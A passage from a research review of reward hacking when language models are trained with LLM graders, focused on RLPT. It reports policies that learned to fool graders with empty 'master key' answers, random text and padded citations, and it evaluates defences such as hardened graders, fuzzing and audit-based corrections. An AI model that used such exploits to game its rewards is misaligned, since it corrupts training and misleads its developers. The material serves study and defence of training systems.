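| Checks only that the explanation names the right decision | 0.714 | 0.23 |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 | 0.47 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 | 0.46 and 0.56 |

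The last two rewards do not penalize irrelevant features, so the policy learned to cite too many. One printed explanation cites eight features when only three matter, and it gets a perfect training reward of 1.00 but a true reward of 0.55. In the two runs with the last reward, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The explanations also got slightly shorter, so a researcher who monitored only their length would have missed the exploit.

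The language-model judge did no measurable harm. Arunkumar and colleagues used Claude Haiku to read each explanation and list the features it cited. The resulting reward was too high at first, at 0.884 when the true value was 0.731, and the researchers had expected the policy to exploit it. But GRPO-style training compares rollouts with each other, so scoring every rollout a little too high does little damage. Ranking errors matter more. The judge ranked the worse of two explanations higher 9% of the time, compared with about 21% for the reward that checks only whether the cited features settle the decision.

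This is weak evidence for language models as graders of meaning. The judge only extracted features, and a program calculated the reward, so the judge never decided whether two texts were equivalent. The result also comes from a single run of 150 steps with eight rollouts per step, or 1,200 rollouts in total, which is fewer than RLPT grades in one step.

In ten further comparisons on a second implementation, the flawed reward in the last row always produced a lower true reward than the exact reward did, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. The researchers could not explain the difference. With one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, a better starting point increased the loss from 0.017 to 0.087. This fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion that a policy can exploit a weakness only if it is capable enough.

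### Whether RLPT's policy has exploited its grader

Li and colleagues say reward hacking could limit how far RLPT scales, but they report no oracle check, so their results can't show what share of the rewards went to correct predictions.

They do rule out the most extreme failure. The training reward for Qwen3-8B-Base stayed at or below about 0.20, so an output that worked nine times out of ten, like the one in Zhao and colleagues' failed run, could have made up at most 22% of its predictions. The responses also grew longer during training, whereas that run's outputs shrank to a few words. An exploit that worked less often could still have spread.

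Rising benchmark scores are limited evidence that RLPT's policy did not exploit its grader. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 2.77 points over the cold start, so training did not destroy its ability to answer exam questions. But RLPT trains the policy to write the next sentence of a document, and the policy could learn a trick for that prompt while still answering exam questions normally. Exploitation did lower benchmark scores in Huang and colleagues' runs, where the policy was trained and tested on the same kind of problem, so a policy that wrote a bracket in training would probably write one in the test too.

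A gain on benchmarks doesn't show that the rewards were accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved considerably even with spurious rewards.

The length of training also matters. Huang and colleagues' three failures began after about 200, 400 and 450 steps. RLPT's main runs lasted 512 steps, long enough for a similar failure to appear. But its comparison of weak graders stopped at step 128, when all three of Huang and colleagues' failing runs would still have shown no sign of failure.

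Several of the exploits in this section could carry over to predicted sentences, some more easily than others.

| Exploit | Where a policy learned it | How it might work in RLPT |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol or heading with no content | Huang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues | The grader could fill in the missing sentence from the reference |
| Random text | Huang and colleagues | Possible, but nobody has tested it against long references in prose |
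| Only part of the required content | Mahmoud and colleagues | One fact matches and another is wrong |
| Right topic, wrong claim | Mahmoud and colleagues | The prediction suits the document but differs from the real sentence |
| Extra content | Arunkumar and colleagues | The prefix rule should reject it, unless the text continues past the end of the reference |

The partial and topical matches are probably a greater risk than a lone bracket, which a policy that starts with full sentences would rarely write. These matches look like ordinary predictions, the policy already produces them by accident, and they occurred with gpt-oss-120b in the rubric study.

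RLPT's low success rate gives all of these exploits a larger advantage over honest attempts. In the mathematics runs, honest attempts succeeded about half the time, so an exploit had to work more often than that to earn more reward. For RLPT's smaller Qwen model, an exploit that worked 15% of the time would already earn more than the average attempt.

An oracle check that scored 1,000 predictions at each of ten checkpoints would add 10,000 verdicts to the 4.2 million in a full training run, an increase of only about 0.24%. Finding a suitable oracle would be harder. Huang and colleagues could rely on GPT-4o because people had confirmed its judgments on short answers, but someone would first have to do the same for predicted sentences.

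## Making the reward harder to exploit

An oracle check can show that a policy is exploiting its grader, but only after the exploit has become common. Developers can try to prevent exploitation by training a grader to reject known exploits, by changing its instructions, or by calculating the reward directly from the real text. Almost all tests of better graders and prompts use questions with reference answers, so their performance on predicted sentences must largely be inferred.

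### Training a grader to reject empty answers

To train Master-RM to reject master keys, Zhao and colleagues began with the 160,000 graded answers used to train Multi-sub RM. They sampled 20,000 of them and had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution to each question. They kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as an incorrect answer. One such sentence lists the mode, median and average of some donations as values to find, but gives none of them.

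The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples. They made sure that none of the ten keys in their test appeared in the new data.

| Grader | Average false positive rate on keys | Highest rate | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% | 80.20% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.00% | 82.50% | 0.91 |
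| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.45% | 84.40% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.15% | 86.80% | 0.87 |

Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B start from the same model and use the same prompt, so the difference between them comes from the 20,000 extra examples. These cut the average rate from 1.1% to 0.1%. But training on ordinary verdicts had already cut it from the original model's 12.6% to 1.1%, which is most of the improvement.

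Master-RM-7B doesn't seem to have achieved this by rejecting more answers of every kind. Accuracy on real attempts hardly changed, and macro F1 on the hard set, which falls if a grader rejects too many answers, rose from 78.42% to 80.98%.

Master-RM also learned to reject punctuation and blank spaces, although its extra training examples were all sentences. Nearly all of its remaining errors are on NaturalReasoning, where the 7-billion-parameter version accepted a colon as an answer 2.9% of the time. At that rate, answering with a colon would get less reward on average than making real attempts that succeed 10% of the time, so training would not favor it.

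The remedy needs just 20,000 short solutions and one pass of fine-tuning, but Zhao and colleagues tested it only on fixed outputs and did not train a policy with Master-RM. They suggest that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work, may also mislead graders. The extra examples cover neither those phrases nor answers that match only part of the reference.

The recipe would also need changes for RLPT. A good RLPT prediction is usually a single sentence, and under the prefix rule the opening of a correct prediction is also correct, so cutting predictions short and labelling them wrong would produce many false labels. Real sentences with a changed year or an invented cause might be more suitable wrong examples, but this is an inference from the rule that Zhao and colleagues did not test.

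### Graders that output only a verdict

Huang and colleagues found that the policy's random text fooled a grader that reasoned before giving its verdict. They also tested xVerify, another team's pair of discriminative graders, meaning graders that output a verdict directly. The table shows how often four fine-tuned graders accepted three of the 13 kinds of deliberately bad answer.

| Grader | Reasons first? | Assurances that the answer is correct | Symbols | Random text |
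|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | No | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | No | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers then trained a policy on DeepscaleR with xVerify-3B-Ia, again using rules to accept the easy cases first. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's oracle reward. The run continued to step 550, about 100 steps past the point where the reward from R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B had diverged from the oracle reward in the same setup.

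The policy's AIME24 score was still at its highest, 21.7, in the final steps. The best checkpoints from the other DeepscaleR runs scored between 15.3 and 20.4. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and this is one run, so the results are better evidence that training remained stable than that xVerify produces a stronger policy.

Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why xVerify resists exploitation. It writes no reasoning that a bad answer could steer towards acceptance, and training only on right-or-wrong verdicts may have taught it to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

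Zhao and colleagues' results fit the explanation about training better. Their general-purpose graders also replied only YES or NO, yet Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted two-thirds of the empty answers. Multi-sub RM, which also gives only a verdict but was trained on labelled verdicts, accepted 1.1%. Leaving out the reasoning is therefore not enough to protect a general-purpose grader. The fine-tuned graders also differ in size and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

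A grader that writes a single word is fast, but it can't work through a calculation or explain its verdict to someone investigating a problem. Of the correct answers that the rules had missed, xVerify-3B-Ia recognized 78% on average, compared with 86% for General-Verifier. Training such a grader for RLPT would require labelled predictions, and any change to the rule for a match would require new labels.

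### Reasoning and voting

Changing the prompt is easier than training a new grader. Zhao and colleagues asked four general-purpose graders to reason step by step, sampled five verdicts for each answer, and took the majority. The table shows the average false positive rate on the ten keys before and after this change.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
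| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% → 5.3% | 9.0% → 34.6% | 66.2% → 43.4% | 55.0% → 30.8% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% → 34.5% | 15.2% → 23.9% | 76.6% → 66.8% | 83.0% → 48.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 95.5% | 12.8% → 87.6% | 83.4% → 96.7% | 79.1% → 77.9% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 81.0% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 85.6% → 42.5% |
| AIME | 54.0% → 38.1% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 89.1% → 57.4% | 82.0% → 7.9% |

The effect depends on both the model and the dataset. Llama-3-8B improved on all five datasets, while Qwen2.5-7B got worse on all five. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B went from accepting one in eight empty answers to seven in eight. Every other model improved on the two general datasets, but most of the false acceptance rates there are still far too high for training.

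Voting can reduce errors only if the grader is usually right about a given answer. If each verdict is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the majority of five is wrong with probability

10*e*³(1 − *e*)² + 5*e*⁴(1 − *e*) + *e*⁵

If a grader takes the majority of five independent verdicts, an error rate of 10% falls to 0.9%, but an error rate of 70% rises to 84%. Voting therefore makes an exploit that usually fools the grader succeed more often. The five verdicts also come from the same model and prompt, so their errors tend to coincide. Zhao and colleagues introduced reasoning and voting together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

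The change multiplies the number of verdicts by five and adds a passage of reasoning to each one. The table gives little reason to expect that it would make RLPT's rewards more accurate. To find out, a developer would have to test the particular grader on the kind of text it will judge.

### Leaving out the question

Zhao and colleagues tested whether graders solve the question themselves. Their test also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to show the grader only the policy's answer and the reference.

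| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B, with question → without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question → without |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% → 4.9% | 9.0% → 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% → 50.1% | 15.2% → 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 0.0% | 12.8% → 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 2.8% | 22.1% → 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.0% |

The average fell in every case, and the shorter prompt slightly reduces the computation needed for grading. But some individual keys still worked. Without the question in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B still accepted *Solution* on 22.2% of MATH problems, and the larger model accepted it on 62.4% of NaturalReasoning questions. Lyu and colleagues' prompt also left out the question, and Qwen2.5-7B still accepted *Thought process:* on most of their mathematics problems.

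The drawback is that some answers make sense only with the question. Zhao and colleagues recommend the change for mathematics but advise caution elsewhere. They measured its effect only on empty answers, so their results don't show how many correct answers the grader would start to reject.

RLPT's grader already works under similar conditions because it never receives the preceding context. It therefore can't work out how the document should continue and approve the reference on that basis, which probably removes one source of false positives. The protection may be weak for prose, because the larger Qwen model improved least on NaturalReasoning, which is probably the dataset closest to RLPT's task. But the smaller model improved a great deal there, so the effect on gpt-oss-120b is hard to predict.

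Withholding context also harms grading more in prose than in mathematics, because prose is full of words such as *she* and *this condition*, whose meaning depends on context. A possible compromise is to grade each prediction twice, with and without the context, and reward it only if both verdicts are positive. This would remove false positives that occur under only one of the prompts, but it would double the grading computation and still reject some predictions that depend on context. Another option is to rewrite each reference before training so that it names the people and things it refers to. Both ideas are untested inferences from the results on questions.

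### Testing a grader before training

A developer can look for a grader's weaknesses before a policy finds them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) did this with fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs. He tested reward checkers for arithmetic, short Python functions and tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software. He built a deliberately faulty version and a strict version of each checker, then generated outputs whose correct verdict he knew in advance.

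The faulty checkers accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict checkers accepted none. Ray added the faults himself, so the high rates are little evidence of how common such faults are. The intermediate results are more useful because they show which repairs matter. One arithmetic checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers because it looked at the first number anywhere in the text. Requiring a marked final answer reduced the number accepted to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference, and comparing numbers more strictly eliminated the rest.

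Ray also tested existing software. The math-verify program accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the right number in passing without presenting it as the final answer, so whether accepting them is an error depends on how strictly the task defines an answer. A stricter program accepted none of them and still recognized all 40 correct answers, but it could read only 76 of the 100 outputs, while math-verify could read 90.

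A third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A test therefore needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones, or a checker that rejects everything will get a perfect score.

Faults like these can be very easy to find by trial and error. Ray drew outputs from a fixed collection, submitted them to the faulty checkers, and found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. In another experiment, a simple search that kept and varied high-reward outputs reached an average reward of 0.967 from the faulty arithmetic checker, but only 15.4% of the outputs passed the strict checker. The collections already contained exploits, so a policy that has to invent its own would probably take longer.

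Ray did not test language-model graders, but the method would suit them. For RLPT, a developer could take 1,000 real sentences and make ten variants of each, such as a paraphrase, a changed year, a negation, a sentence on the same topic, a stock phrase, a bracket and a blank. For most variants, the correct verdict would be clear from how they were made, but someone would need to check the paraphrases. The test would require 10,000 verdicts, not many more than the 8,192 in one RLPT step.

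Such a test covers only the exploits its designer thinks of, so passing it is a reason to start training, but checks are still needed during training.

### Auditing during training

Huang and colleagues' oracle check revealed all three of their failures and gave evidence that nothing had gone wrong in the run with xVerify. Developers can use the check to decide when to stop training and which earlier checkpoint to keep, but it does not correct the policy.

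A smaller average reward makes the gap between the training reward and the oracle reward harder to notice. If RLPT's grader accepts 10% of predictions and half of those are wrong, the training reward is 0.10 and the oracle reward is 0.05, a gap of only 0.05. It would be better to track the share of accepted predictions that the oracle rejects.

Moya and colleagues change the training itself, using audits that reveal whether accepted responses are correct. The obvious correction, making the exploits found by audits less likely, may also make correct responses less likely because they depend on many of the same parameters.

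They avoid this by removing part of the correction. Let *p*_G be the probability of a correct response, *p*_H the probability of an exploit, and **g** the direction in parameter space that raises the total acceptance rate *p*_G + *p*_H fastest. Ordinary training moves along **g**. The gradient ∇*p*_H is the direction that makes exploits more likely fastest, and its part at right angles to **g** is

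**v** = ∇*p*_H − **g** (**g** · ∇*p*_H) / ‖**g**‖²

The corrected training direction is **g** − λ**v**, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because **v** is at right angles to **g**, a very small correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Every accepted response is either correct or an exploit, so any probability that the correction takes from exploits must go to correct responses.

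For example, suppose the policy has two parameters, with **g** = (1, 0) and ∇*p*_H = (0.4, 0.2). The gradient of *p*_G is **g** − ∇*p*_H = (0.6, −0.2). The table shows the rates of change from each correction alone, with λ = 1.

| Correction | Direction | Change in exploits | Change in correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight away from exploits | (−0.4, −0.2) | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| At right angles to **g** | (0, −0.2) | −0.04 | +0.04 |

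The second correction is more selective but weaker. In this example, ordinary training along **g** increases exploits at a rate of 0.4, so λ must exceed 10 before exploits become less common.

Moya and colleagues also derive a limit on *h*, the share of accepted responses that are exploits:

*h*(*t*) ≤ e^(−λκ*t*) · *h*(0) + (*D* / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκ*t*))

*D* is the greatest pressure towards exploits from ordinary training, and κ measures how effectively the correction can act on the policy. If *D* is 0.4 and λκ is 1, a share that starts at 50% falls to at most 12% by time 3 and approaches a limit of 10%, which a stronger correction would lower.

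The method worked very well in the digit task, where ordinary GRPO had left almost no correct answers. Auditing every accepted response brought correctness to 97.2%, only two points higher than auditing about a quarter of them. In a simulation with a small neural network, the simple correction at first made both exploits and correct responses less likely, while the projected correction made exploits less likely and correct responses more likely.

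These results depend on reliable labels. The proof assumes that the audits cover every exploit the policy uses and that the verifier never rejects a correct response. RLPT's grader almost certainly rejects some correct predictions, and the policy can write an enormous variety of wrong ones. Real training also estimates its directions from samples and takes larger steps, so the correction may not preserve the acceptance rate exactly.

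Labels would be the main expense for RLPT. With an average reward of 0.10, a full run would produce about 420,000 accepted predictions. Auditing a quarter of them would require 105,000 labels, or 1,750 hours of human work at a minute per label. A stronger language model could supply the labels faster, but the policy could then learn to exploit any errors that the two models share.

### Matching the real text exactly

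Replacing the grader with a fixed calculation avoids errors of judgment. Dong and colleagues' RPT does this by rewarding a prediction only if its bytes match the start of the real text and it ends where a token of that text ends.

Suppose the context ends with *The factory closed in* and the real text continues *1974 because the river flooded.* If a tokenizer makes the year, each word and the full stop separate tokens, the token boundaries come after 4, 12, 16, 22, 30 and 31 bytes.

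| Prediction | Matches the real bytes? | Ends at a token boundary? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *1974* | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| *1974 because* | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| *197* | Yes | No | 0 |
| *1947* | No | Yes | 0 |
| *1974 since* | No | No | 0 |

The boundary condition stops the policy from earning a reward by predicting only the digit *1*, which begins almost every year in a modern history. Because the comparison is exact, a colon or a sentence on the right topic earns a reward only if it comes next in the document.

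The drawback is that this brings back the problem that led researchers to use language models as graders, because a model that predicts *since* gets no reward when the author wrote *because*. This matters less for a single token than for a sentence, as the preceding words often leave only one natural choice. But Dong and colleagues deliberately trained on tokens that were hard for a small model to predict. Some of those tokens require reasoning, but others may be hard only because several words would fit equally well.

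Dong and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, to reason before predicting each next token in text from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. On the easiest of three groups of test tokens, training raised its accuracy after reasoning from 3.31% to 45.11%. Most of that gain probably came from learning how to do the task, because the original model already got 41.60% by predicting the next token directly. The trained model beat the original's direct predictions by 3.5 points on this group and 3.3 on the hardest.

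As in RLPT, a correct guess also earns the full reward even if the reasoning before it is nonsense.

### Rewarding useful reasoning

*RLP* introduced a reward that doesn't require the policy to write a prediction at all. The policy writes a passage of reasoning, *c*, and the reward measures how much that passage raises the probability of the real next token, *x*:

*r*(*c*) = log *p*(*x* | context, *c*) − log *p̄*(*x* | context)

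Here *p* is the current model's probability and *p̄* comes from a slowly updated copy that doesn't see the reasoning. After each training step, each of the copy's parameters becomes a weighted average of its old value (99.9%) and the current model's value (0.1%). The lag is meant to discourage reward hacking. The current model would drift too far from a copy that never changed, while a copy with no lag would push the reward towards zero and, in the researchers' words, "invite degenerate strategies".

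In the factory example, suppose the copy gives *1974* a probability of 0.05.

| Reasoning | Probability of *1974* afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls that an earlier paragraph dates the flood to 1974 | 0.40 | +2.08 |
| Adds nothing useful | 0.05 | 0 |
| Argues for 1947 | 0.02 | −0.92 |

On average over real text, this reward equals the amount by which the reasoning reduces the model's ordinary prediction loss. It also gives useful information when every attempt would be wrong. Under RPT or RLPT, if all eight predictions fail, each gets a reward of zero and the policy learns nothing. RLP can still favor reasoning that raises the probability of the right year from 5% to 10%.

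RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.32 to 36.03, while next-token training on the same text raised it to 30.85. After identical further training, the RLP model scored 42.51 and the next-token model scored 39.90. In principle, RLP can reward reasoning before every token, but here the researchers applied it to only one randomly chosen token per document.

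### How these methods compare with RLPT

Li and colleagues compared RLPT with RPT and RLP on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. RLPT averaged 42.59, while the two methods without a grader averaged 38.99 and 37.55. These results suggest that using a grader that accepts paraphrases helps considerably more than the grader's errors hurt.

Li and colleagues had to reproduce both competing methods, which makes the comparison less decisive. Both reproductions scored below the cold-start checkpoint's 40.03, so if the runs started from that checkpoint, both methods made the model worse. The methods produced gains in their original papers, but under different conditions. Dong and colleagues used a much larger model already trained in reasoning, and they selected difficult tokens. The 5.7-point gain in *RLP* was measured from the base model, without a cold start. A cold start may already teach some of the same habits,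 which would leave RLP less to add.

Each team's method also scored best in that team's own tests. *RLP* reports a lead of nearly 4% over RPT on the same base model, which is between one and two points if the percentage is relative. An independent comparison that put equal effort into tuning each method would be more convincing than either result.

Even a fair comparison of benchmark scores would not isolate the effect of the grader, because RLPT predicts a whole sentence while RPT and RLP train on individual tokens. RLPT's lead could come from the longer target. A more direct test would be to train two policies to predict the same sentences, one with a grader and the other with a reward calculated from the real sentence.

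### Scoring a whole sentence by its likelihood

RLP's calculation extends naturally to a sentence or a free-form answer. For a reference with tokens *x*₁ to *xₙ*, the reward could be the average gain over all of them:

*r*(*c*) = (1/*n*) Σ [log *p*(*xⱼ* | context, *c*, *x*₁ … *xⱼ*₋₁) − log *p̄*(*xⱼ* | context, *x*₁ … *xⱼ*₋₁)]

This approach needs no grader, and a bracket or a heading can't pass as an answer because the formula scores only the real text. But the formula introduces its own weaknesses.

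A policy can earn more reward by imitating the author's style than by working out the facts. The reference *The factory closed in 1974 because the river flooded* has nine words. If each word is one token, reasoning that raises the probability of the year from 0.05 to 0.40 and changes nothing else earns 2.08/9, or 0.23. Reasoning that imitates the historian's style and makes every word 30% more probable earns 0.26.

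The logarithm can also give large rewards for changes that hardly matter. Raising a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 gives a reward of 2.30, slightly more than raising the year's probability from 0.05 to 0.40, although the policy would still almost never write that word.

A reward based on the probability of the real text can favor reasoning that reaches no conclusion. If the reasoning lists 1972, 1974 and 1976 as possible years for a factory's closing, the probability of the real year might rise from 0.05 to about one-third. The list is useful for prediction, but a policy trained on this reward may learn to list possibilities where a reader would want an answer. RLPT's grader judges a finished sentence, so the policy has to commit to an answer.

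The formula also measures only the probability of the author's exact wording. If the reasoning leads the policy towards *Flooding on the river shut the plant*, the probability of *The factory closed* may fall even though the meaning is right. A grader would accept the paraphrase, so replacing the grader with a likelihood removes some false positives but adds false negatives.

The likelihood might therefore be more useful for choosing which of a grader's verdicts to audit. If the grader accepts a prediction but the reasoning that led to the prediction made the real sentence less probable, the prediction is either a paraphrase in unusual words or a possible exploit. Checking these cases first could find exploits with fewer labels than checking a random sample, but a random sample would still be needed to estimate how common exploits are.
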